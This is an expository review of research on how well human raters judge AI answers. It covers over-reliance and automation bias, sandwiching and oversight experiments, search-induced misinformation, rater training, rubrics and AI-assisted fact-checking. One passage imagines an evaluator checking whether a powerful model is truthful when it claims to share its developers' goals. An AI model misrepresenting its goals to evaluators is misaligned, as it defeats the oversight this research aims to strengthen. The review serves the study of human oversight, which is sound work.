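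### One ability or many

The evidence suggests that monitoring is partly a general ability. If it were fully general, a developer could train raters on easy material with known answers and then let them judge anything. Bellon, Fias and De Smedt (2020), in *Metacognition across domains*, asked children after each arithmetic or spelling question whether they thought their answer was right. Among 147 children aged eight and nine, those who monitored themselves well in one subject tended to do so in the other, even after the researchers accounted for their ability in each. The study found no such relationship among 77 children aged seven and eight.

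Bellon and colleagues also describe research by Gregory Schraw and others, who found that adults' monitoring was correlated across eight subjects, from history to the number of calories in food. Schraw suggested that people use both a general monitoring process and their knowledge of the subject. Steyvers and Peters similarly think that some processes are shared between perception, memory and other kinds of thinking, while others are specific to one of them.

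Erickson and Heit's study is useful mainly as evidence that overconfidence varies by subject. Students overestimated their mathematics scores by 23 points, more than in biology or literature, although most of them had failed mathematics the year before. Their estimates of their scores in one subject didn't predict their estimates in another, but this is weak evidence against a general monitoring ability. There were only 40 students, and a student who monitored themselves well in both subjects could still correctly expect a high score in one and a low score in the other.

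Even if judging one's own accuracy is partly a general skill, a rater who does it well in one subject may do it badly in another. Suppose a rater judging drug trials is right 80% of the time and has learned from feedback to report 80% confidence. If they move to tax memoranda, where they are right only 55% of the time, and still report 80%, they are overconfident by 25 percentage points. Because the training worked on drug trials, both the rater and the developer may be slower to notice.

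The warning signs also change with the subject. A rater may have learned to distrust any claim about a drug trial that rests on one of many secondary outcomes. In tax memoranda, the warning signs might include a rule that applies only to companies or an exemption that has expired. A rater who doesn't know them will rely instead on how clear and familiar the text seems.

The developer can correct the rater's overall level of confidence by having them judge a batch of tax memoranda that experts have already judged, with feedback at the end. People in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments did most of their learning in one round of 200 judgements, so a single batch might be enough. A smaller batch measures accuracy less precisely. The standard error of a 55% accuracy rate is about 7 percentage points with 50 memoranda and about 3.5 with 200. But if the feedback is only "right" or "wrong",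 it won't teach the rater which exemptions have expired, so they may learn to report 55% confidence without learning which memoranda to doubt.

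## Revising: changing a verdict when the evidence calls for it

A rater who doubts a verdict can look for more evidence, and should change the verdict if the evidence goes against it. People find this hard even when they try to be careful. An AI's answer can make it harder by giving them something to believe before they start looking.

### Automation bias, confirmation bias and over-reliance

Suppose a woman who has rented a flat for three months asks a model how much notice she must give before moving out, and the model's answer is two months. Her lease requires one month's notice during the first year and two months' notice after that. A rater has to judge the answer with the lease on the screen.

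*Automation bias* is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. A rater with this bias knows the model is usually right, so they only skim the lease. They would have read it closely if a colleague had given the same answer.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes. A rater whose own lease requires two months' notice may search the document for "two months", find the words, and stop before reading that the requirement applies only after the first year. People can also judge opposing evidence too harshly. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer scrutinising arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

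*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Either bias can cause this outcome, and so can haste, such as when a rater approves the answer because their shift is about to end. A rater who skims the lease because they trust the model has automation bias even if the model is right, but they over-rely on it only if the model is wrong.

The two biases can also work together. A rater may believe the model because it is usually right, and then read the lease for evidence that the model is right this time.

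### When people and a model beat both

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early sandwiching experiment, in which non-experts worked with a model that outperformed them on the task. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions and could ask a chatbot anything they liked. Some questions came from exams in specialised subjects. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in the five minutes participants had for each question.

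| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone. They learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between, to check whether its answers were consistent.

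The experiment was small, with five people for each kind of question. Bowman and colleagues also left out the best person in each group, who had outperformed the model unaided. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which raters in real use could not. With the model's help, participants' average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, and they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

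In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for the success on exam questions. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

This strategy can raise accuracy a lot even if nobody evaluates the model's answers. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among the four options on the other 57%. Alone, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25, or 57%, as they did in the experiment. The model also scored 57% on its own. If people copy it whenever they don't know the answer, and it does equally well on those questions, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or 75%, which also matches the experiment. The match is probably partly luck, since real people have hunches and the model may have done worse on questions that people found hard. But it shows that people can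 get this result without any skill at catching the model's mistakes. The strategy stops beating the model alone once the model correctly answers every question that people can answer themselves.

The conversations give this explanation some support. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning were the main reason for their success, one might expect longer conversations to go better. However, people probably asked more about harder questions, so these figures don't show that questioning did any harm.

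On the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the length of a conversation and accuracy. Participants hadn't read the stories, so they couldn't have succeeded by relying on what they already knew. One reliable method, which anyone who can read can use, was to ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story.

### Questioning the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on topics that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and an invented language called Lojban. They recruited 192 people online in the UK and gave each of them one two-option question on each topic. Participants first stated how likely they thought each option was to be correct. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without using the internet, and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not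 always. When the researchers had asked it directly, it had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly.

A tutorial taught all participants the methods that had seemed to work in the earlier experiment, such as asking about specific facts and clearing the conversation to look for contradictions. Before questioning the model, half of them also read two model-written arguments, one for each option.

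Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%, so participants would have scored higher by accepting all of its answers. People who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved.

The arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. They also made people less willing to follow the model in general. The odds that people gave to its answer typically tripled if they had read both arguments, and grew fivefold if they hadn't. Because the model was usually right, this caution made the Brier scores of people who had read the arguments about 14% worse.

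The model was wrong on one question per participant, so the 192 participants had 192 chances in total to catch a mistake. They reached the right answer in 72 of these cases, or 38%. The overall results imply that they also did not accept about 18% of the model's right answers. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, lower than the 0.9 of Rater C in the earlier example.

Even the 38% overstates how well people could catch mistakes. In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked. In a few others, the participant apparently chose the right option by accident or already knew it. That left 40 cases, about 21% of the chances, in which people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work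 on a model whose wrong answers are consistent with each other.

Everyone took the tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with numeracy (0.25) and skill at judging logical arguments (0.15), and was not significantly correlated with performance on puzzles that have tempting wrong answers. Half the participants knew they could earn £6 for a good questioning strategy, but this had no significant effect.

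### Researching the answer

Participants in that experiment typically spent seven minutes on a question and had no independent source to check. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK and gave them about 20 minutes per question to do research online without using AI. Each person answered 48 questions on the same kinds of subject over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. They stated their confidence in each option before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after their research. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

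Half the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the list included looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that differed between the options.

People with this guidance scored 73% and people without it scored 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. In the first of two recruitment waves, the guided group did significantly worse, at 72% compared with 74%. There was no significant difference in the second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for most questions they got right and had somewhat different instructions. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the same work, reports one likely reason why the guidance didn't help. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought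 only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had learned something. But someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer as they searched.

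Participants often said they had become more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the model. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, said they had "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Finding nothing is some evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. If s is the chance that a search would expose a wrong answer, and it never casts doubt on a right one, then

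$$\text{odds after finding nothing} = \frac{\text{odds before}}{1 - s}$$

If a model is right 75% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right are 3 to 1. A lawyer who would find 90% of mistakes can raise those odds to 30 to 1, or 97%, after checking the answer and finding none. A non-expert who would find only 20% of mistakes should raise them only to 3.75 to 1, or 79%, after the same result.

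Raters could learn to ask how likely they were to have found a mistake if there was one. This is hard to estimate in an unfamiliar subject, because a rater who doesn't know what a contradiction would look like can't easily tell how often they miss one. Practice on questions with known answers could give them a rough figure.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, and suggest that people treated support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. This is plausible, but automation bias may also have contributed, since all participants knew that the answer came from a usually reliable AI. The experimenters could have separated the two by telling some participants that a person had written the answer. The study also included only 12 wrong answers, and GPT-4 may have made mistakes on questions where online sources are also misleading.

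Ten other people researched the 48 questions without seeing any AI answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answers may pull people's scores towards the model's own, which helps weak researchers and holds back good ones. However, this group was very small and people weren't assigned to it at random.

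### When a search finds bad evidence

Doing research can also mislead people who are willing to change their minds. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. The answer key came from professional fact-checkers, who judged the same articles.

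In the first experiment, about 1,750 people judged false or misleading articles within two days of publication, and the researchers encouraged a random half of them to search online. Those encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false article true. The increase was similar in a later experiment on articles several months old (6.6 points) and in one on articles about COVID-19 (6.7 points).

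In another experiment, 1,010 people judged a false article, then searched online and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed theirs to false. Confirmation bias can't easily explain this, because it should have kept people at their first verdict. They revised their verdicts in response to the evidence they found, which was often bad.

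In the last experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded the Google results people saw. Searching increased belief in false articles among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers didn't control which results people saw, so other differences between the two groups may also have contributed.

The wording of a search strongly affected what people found. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that lockdowns and vaccine mandates could cause an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did. A course could easily teach raters to describe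 a claim in neutral words when they search, instead of pasting a sentence from the model's answer.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. In the first experiment, belief rose by 7.2 points for true articles and 5.7 for false ones, so people mostly became more trusting rather than better at telling the two apart. Players of *Bad News*, by contrast, mostly became more suspicious. When people judged the same article before and after searching, belief rose by 7.1 points for false articles but only 2.1 for true ones, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

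Not every study has found that searching increases belief in misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search, and the average rating of the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. However, they already found the videos fairly unconvincing before searching. The lower ratings also don't show whether they became better at telling misleading videos from accurate ones.

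### Getting people to reconsider

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued that several biases arise because people don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested a remedy, getting people to consider the opposite, in two experiments. One was about how people interpret new evidence on social issues, and the other was about how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Recchia and colleagues cite this work as evidence that explicitly considering alternatives can reduce confirmation bias.

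A rater can use this method by assuming that an answer is wrong and asking what the mistake would most likely be. For the lease, that might mean looking for exceptions to the two-month rule. But a rater who knows no Lojban will struggle to think of a likely mistake in a Lojban translation. A model can supply the opposing argument, as in the experiment with GPT-3.5. However, people who read both arguments in that experiment also trusted the model less in general, even though it was usually right.

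Another method is to have people commit to a verdict before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this on 199 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a substitute with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they are meant to make people think instead of judging quickly.

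| Share of answers with the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. This is a useful reduction, but they still did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

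The forcing designs helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes but made almost no difference to accuracy across all questions. This implies that people did worse with them when the AI was right, with accuracy falling from roughly 72% to 67%, because they accepted fewer of its good suggestions. A developer may still want these designs if missed errors are especially harmful.

The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than having to wait. People found these designs more complex. In general, the more they liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when its suggestions were wrong. A developer who picks the interface raters prefer could therefore end up with more over-reliance.

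People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient alone, though.

The later experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggest that committing first isn't enough when people know little about the subject. Everyone stated their own view before seeing the model's answer, and most still moved towards that answer when it was wrong. No group saw the answer first, so Recchia and colleagues can't say whether committing helped a little. It would plausibly help more with meals, because people can see the rice on a plate. Without AI, they found the right ingredient about half the time from a list of around ten. On law, medicine and Lojban,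 their first answers were right 55% of the time with only two options, which is barely better than chance, so they had little reason to defend them against a model that is usually right.

### Habits and interfaces

Buçinca and colleagues distinguish forcing functions, which intervene at the moment of decision, from educational strategies, which teach people about biases in advance. They cite studies of doctors in which forcing functions such as checklists and pauses improved diagnoses more than education did. If the same is true of raters, developers may get more from redesigning the rating interface than from teaching raters about confirmation bias.

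But an interface that makes people stop and think doesn't necessarily teach them to do so without it. Buçinca and colleagues measured each design only while people were using it, on 12 questions at a time. They didn't test whether people who had practised committing to an answer first kept doing so once suggestions appeared immediately. The tutorial in the experiment with GPT-3.5 came closer to teaching a lasting skill, since participants had to remember the methods and decide when to use them. But the tutorial typically took 18 minutes, and participants used what they had learned straight away, so nobody knows whether they would have remembered it a month later.

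A developer that controls the interface may not need raters to keep up the habit of forming their own view first, because it can hide the model's answer every time until they have recorded a verdict. A hospital that buys its software from another company may not be able to do this, so its staff would have to remember on their own. Even when the answer is hidden, a rater in a hurry can enter "50%" without thinking and click through to see it.

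Hiding the answer also doesn't help if the rater can guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of an evaluator checking whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. The evaluator knows what the model will claim, has seen it do well on other tasks, and may work for an organisation that hopes the claim is true.

Researchers could test whether revising can become a habit by comparing three groups of raters. They would teach the first group to commit to a verdict and write down what evidence would change it. The second group would follow the same steps only because the interface prompted them to, and the third would get neither the training nor the prompts. Some weeks later, all three groups would judge answers on a new subject without prompts. The training would have worked if the first group rejected more wrong answers than the other groups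 without rejecting more right ones.

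## Training on the rating task itself

Schoenfeld's questions and the lessons in lateral reading taught general habits and left people to apply them to later tasks on their own. Employers and exam boards more often train people on the particular rating task they are about to do. This training can give raters a shared standard, examples, feedback on errors, and practice.

Suppose a phone company wants raters to score a chatbot's answers to customers from 1 to 5. A customer asks how to cancel a contract, and the chatbot explains the procedure correctly but leaves out a £60 fee. One rater gives the answer a 4 because everything in it is true, and another gives it a 2. A shared standard could settle this by capping the score at 2 for any answer that omits a charge. Examples would show raters what such an answer looks like. A rater might learn from feedback that they overlooked a missing fee in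 six of the last 20 answers they scored, and practice would make them quicker at finding fees in the contract.

A rater can't tell from any of this whether the fee is legal. Someone who knows consumer law could add that to the standard, but raters would then be following the standard without knowing the law themselves.

Researchers often combine several of these kinds of training, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. They also rarely test people on a different kind of task afterwards, so there is little evidence on whether the gains transfer.

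### Agreeing on a standard

Much of the research on training raters comes from companies that want managers to rate their employees fairly. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed studies of four kinds of training. One, rater error training, warns people about common distortions such as halo, where a good overall impression raises every individual rating, and leniency, where a manager rates everybody too highly. Another, frame-of-reference training, gives raters a standard for each aspect of performance they judge. Raters typically also see examples of good and bad work, practise on recorded performances, and learn how experts rated those performances.

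Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 because rater error training had produced inconsistent results, according to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024). Warning raters about errors could make them less accurate, for example if a manager whose staff really are excellent marks them down after hearing about leniency. *Bad News* had a similar effect on people's trust in headlines.

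Frame-of-reference training does better. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the earlier review with more than four times as many studies and concluded that this training is an effective way to make ratings more accurate. But "accurate" in this research usually means close to the ratings that experts gave the same performance, so the training teaches people to apply the experts' standard. That is what a developer wants if raters disagree about how much a missing fee matters, but it is less useful if they disagree because some can't tell whether an answer is true.

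People who already share a standard may also gain little from such training. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, a study of surgical assessments, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons then assessed trainees stitching and tying knots, and the training had no significant effect. The trial was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but research on exams has produced a similar result. *Must examiners meet in order to standardise their marking?* recounts Greatorex and Bell's 2008 finding that a meeting to standardise marking did little by itself for experienced biology examiners.

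### Can non-teachers mark exams?

Exam boards have tested whether non-teachers can learn to mark to teachers' standard. *Is Teaching Experience Necessary for Reliable Scoring of Extended English Questions?* (Royal-Dawson and Baird, 2009) compared graduates, trainee teachers, teachers and experienced markers. All 57 received the normal training for markers and then marked the same 98 students' work. Teaching experience was unnecessary for most questions, but non-teachers were slightly less reliable on the Shakespeare reading and writing tasks. Royal-Dawson and Baird suggested choosing markers by question type instead of requiring every marker to be a teacher.

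*The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking*, a larger study by Meadows and Billington, also varied how much people knew about the subject. In it, 359 people marked parts of scripts from GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16: 97 examiners, 81 trainee English teachers, 99 undergraduates studying English and 82 studying other subjects. Overall, the four groups marked equally accurately, though the examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates. Consistency matters a great deal when only one person marks a pupil's paper, but less when a developer collects several verdicts on each answer, because scattered errors partly cancel out.

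This is encouraging, but a history student marking a 16-year-old's English essay isn't really a non-expert in the sense used here. The student can understand the whole essay and has probably passed a similar exam. They lack the examiners' view of how much each strength and weakness is worth, which a mark scheme can supply. We can't tell from the study whether the same student could mark university chemistry.

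Neither study tested whether markers could apply their training to a different exam, and England's exam authorities had to guess. When the national tests for 14-year-olds stopped being compulsory, the Qualifications and Curriculum Authority (QCA) allowed people who had marked them to mark the tests for 11-year-olds instead. QCA's *Research into marking quality* (2009) explains that qualified teachers who had taught the younger age group still got priority, although it also reports Meadows and Billington's finding that there was no good reason to consider examiners' backgrounds when recruiting them.

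### Rubrics that experts write for others

A rubric is a written standard for scoring answers, often a list of points that a good answer should contain. The marking criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench are an example. If an expert writes a rubric well, a non-expert may be able to apply it without understanding why each point matters.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot of this kind of training at RAND, an American research organisation. The study was mainly a test of how well language models can mark open-ended answers, with a few people recruited for comparison. Three administrative assistants each scored 47 school essays from 1 to 6, using the same rubric as expert graders. They first practised on eight items and saw the correct score after each.

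Three research assistants, who had taken at most an introductory university course in biology, graded 48 answers to specialised biology questions. A small language model, Mistral-7B, had written the answers. Each question had its own list of 1 to 22 points, and the graders, who received no training, recorded whether the answer included each point.

| Average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale | Essays | Biology |
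|---|---|---|
| Non-experts with the rubric | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 with the rubric | 13% | 12% |

An error of 16% on the essays is a little under one point out of six. The non-experts did slightly worse than the model on both tasks, but the difference in biology was no longer statistically significant once Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders. Nobody graded without a rubric, so the pilot can't show how much the rubrics helped. It also can't show whether the practice items helped, because the two groups differed in much more than their training.

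It is easier for raters to check whether an answer mentions a point than to judge whether it uses the point correctly. For example, an answer might get credit for saying that samples must stay cold, even if it gives a temperature that would ruin them.

Writing rubrics takes time too. If an expert needs two hours to write one and 15 minutes to mark an answer, the rubric saves the expert time only once non-experts have marked more than eight answers to that question. That is realistic for a test that a developer gives to every new model, but much less so for the comparisons used to train a chatbot, where nearly every question is new.

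A good rubric can also make the human rater unnecessary. Marking 47 essays cost $300 per grader at their normal rate of pay, compared with about 19 cents for GPT-4.1. A developer might still want people to check the model's marking, but if a rubric requires little judgment, paying to train non-experts to apply it seems hard to justify.

### Three short lessons in spotting machine-written text

The clearest comparison of instructions with examples is in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021). People recruited through Mechanical Turk each read five stories, news articles or recipes and guessed whether a person or a machine wrote each one. Untrained people were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, an early language model, and 50% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3, its successor. They mostly looked at spelling, grammar and style,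 and often cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions.

Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new people one of three short lessons before the GPT-3 task. The first was a set of instructions to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar or style. In the second, people guessed whether a person or the machine wrote each of three example texts, then saw the right answer with an explanation. The third was similar, but each example was paired with a text from the other source, and people guessed which one the machine had written.

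The table averages the results over the three kinds of text. The false alarms follow from the other published figures.

| Lesson | Machine-written texts identified | Human texts mistaken for machine-written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 39% | 35% | 52% |
| Examples | 50% | 39% | 55% |
| Paired examples | 50% | 45% | 53% |

Only the single examples improved accuracy significantly, and even they didn't do so for stories, news or recipes taken separately. Single and paired examples raised the hit rate by the same amount, but most of the gain from paired examples came from raters becoming more suspicious. Single examples raised d′ from about 0 to about 0.3, while paired examples raised it only to about 0.1. Rater C's d′ was 0.9.

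The single examples also made people more confident. The share of answers in which they chose "definitely" rather than "possibly" rose from about 50% to 65%, while their accuracy rose by only five points. The share of their reasons that concerned the text's content doubled from 25% to 50%, so they had begun to pay attention to the right things, but this doesn't help much if they can't tell what is wrong with the content.

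The untrained group came from an earlier round of the study, so raters weren't randomly assigned to training. The trained raters practised on the same kind of text, from the same model, that they were tested on, which makes their small gains more disappointing. But the training used only three examples, and Clark and colleagues suggest that longer training of carefully selected people might work better.

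### Feedback after every answer

In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave people more feedback on a similar task. They randomly assigned participants to learn the right answer after every text or only at the end of the experiment. Those who received immediate feedback became significantly more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

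Feedback did not make people more accurate in Haddara and Rahnev's experiments with grids of letters. One likely reason it helped people judging texts is that they had false beliefs it could correct, whereas people glancing at a grid of letters have no such misconceptions. Milička and colleagues found that participants started with mistaken ideas about how rigid and how readable AI writing is. A person who expects machines to write stiffly, but keeps finding out that the stiff texts came from people, can learn to look for something else.

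This suggests that feedback could also help raters judge whether answers are true, as long as their mistakes have a pattern, such as trusting any answer with a neat list of references.

Spotting machine-written text is also different from spotting false text. A rater who evaluates a chatbot already knows that a machine wrote every answer, and a sentence can sound mechanical whether it is true or false.

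The difference also affects the cost of training. Researchers who study authorship know who wrote each text because they collected the texts themselves, so they can give feedback on thousands of them for almost nothing. Before raters can get feedback on whether answers are true, somebody has to check every answer. The answers that non-experts most need feedback on are often the ones that take an expert longest to check.

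### Practice at checking facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied people who judged whether answers were true. They took 1,918 sentences from a Google chatbot's answers to real users. A typical sentence might state that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct.

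The raters came from Prolific, an online recruitment service, and the researchers hadn't selected them for skill at checking facts. They read a short tutorial, passed a quiz, and could then research each sentence online. In the first wave of the study, 475 raters worked without AI help and were right 75.1% of the time. In a later wave, raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time, also without AI help.

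The improvement is much larger than anything in Clark's study, but practice may not explain all of it. Nobody randomly assigned people to practise or not, and the better raters may have been more likely to come back. If a third of the original raters had been right 83% of the time and the rest 71%, the average would have been 75%. If only the better third had then returned, accuracy would have risen to 83% without anyone learning anything. That is unlikely, because the later experiments had about as many participants as the first. But a smaller tendency for better raters to return could easily account for part of the rise.

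Some raters had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams at the company, which may have helped them improve. Jain and colleagues describe no feedback on individual sentences, so the raters apparently improved without it. Between those two waves, the researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy on the hardest sentences, so a lack of financial incentive doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

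If most of the sentences were true, accuracy could also have risen because raters became more willing to call sentences true, rather than better at spotting errors.

The paper gives two figures, 80.6% and 84.7%, for the accuracy of the majority vote in the first wave. In the later wave it was 85.8%. If 84.7% is right, individual accuracy rose by almost eight points but majority-vote accuracy by only about one. This could happen if practice mainly corrected scattered mistakes, which other raters were already outvoting, and not misconceptions that raters shared. However, fewer people judged each sentence in the later wave, which makes a majority less reliable and may hide some of the improvement.

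The sentences came from ordinary questions, and a patient person with a search engine could probably check most of them. Practice at finding and reading sources is likely to help a lot with this kind of checking. The study didn't test whether the same people became better at judging legal arguments or computer code.

### When help from an AI stops helping

Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took its most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, a higher share than the raters got right, even in the later wave.

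But the AI was right only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, while the majority vote of the first wave of raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used people's verdicts on these 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest. This raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, though, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

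The second wave tested whether the AI could also help people with the 280 hard sentences, even though it was bad at judging them itself. About 70 people took part in each of ten experiments. Those without help were right 67.3% of the time. People who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, scored 73.3%, a significant improvement. People who saw only the search results scored 68.7%, so the AI's choice of quotations seems to have been the useful part.

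Showing raters more of the AI's work didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict as well as its search results and quotations were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71% for raters without help. But they did significantly worse than raters without help on the sentences it had judged wrongly. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters without help, and did no worse on the sentences it had judged wrongly (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

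By the later wave, raters without help were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, and the search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Perhaps practice had taught people to find good sources themselves. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, scored only 70.0%, significantly worse than those who had no help.

Simple arithmetic shows why a verdict can become more harmful as raters improve. On the hard sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time. A rater who would be right 67.3% of the time alone loses 6.8 percentage points, on average, whenever they copy its verdict instead of using their own judgement. For a rater who would be right 74.1% of the time, the loss is 13.6 points, exactly twice as much. If the more practised rater copies the AI on 30% of the sentences, their accuracy falls to

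$$0.7 \times 74.1\% + 0.3 \times 60.5\% = 70.0\%$$

which is what the raters scored. The exact match is probably luck, since people don't choose at random which verdicts to copy, but it shows that a moderate amount of copying is enough to do this much damage.

Practice also makes the study's best result harder to interpret. Between the second and the later wave, 264 people judged the hard sentences with the help of the search results and quotations. When Jain and colleagues combined their majority verdicts with the AI's, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%, up from 89.3% with the verdicts of the first wave. The researchers acknowledge that many of these raters may have been more experienced, since everyone from the earlier experiments could take part again. In the later wave, the same method reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who had the AI's help, so much of the two-point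 gain may have come from better raters rather than from the AI's help.

A developer that tests an assistant on new raters and then leaves it in place could make its experienced raters worse. Jain and colleagues suggest building assistants that teach raters, but they haven't tested one.

### Accountants who didn't improve

A much larger dataset seems to show that practice has no effect. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) analysed 541,621 decisions by 483 bookkeepers over six months. A model assigned each financial transaction a category, and a bookkeeper either confirmed or corrected it. Sinha and Pandey counted a correction as successful if no other bookkeeper later overturned it.

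In a bookkeeper's first week with a client, 98.6% of corrections survived. The rate stayed between 98.5% and 99.4% however long the bookkeeper had worked with that client, even after more than 16 weeks. Sinha and Pandey conclude that good judgement in this job is a stable trait that companies should select for, because people don't acquire it through experience.

The data don't support such a strong conclusion. In the first week, 98.6% of corrections survived, which left almost no room for improvement. The rate in weeks four to eight was 99.2%, so the share of overturned corrections fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. The survival rate didn't climb steadily, so this may not be learning, but calling it flat overlooks changes that could matter.

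Survival can also overstate quality, because a wrong correction survives if nobody looks at it again. It also excludes the 71% of decisions in which the bookkeeper confirmed the model's choice, so a bookkeeper who learned to catch more of the model's errors wouldn't necessarily score higher.

Sinha and Pandey measured experience from the first time a bookkeeper worked with a particular client, so someone with twenty years in the profession counts as a beginner with each new client. The study therefore tests whether professionals improve as they get to know a client, and provides little evidence about whether novices improve at a new task.

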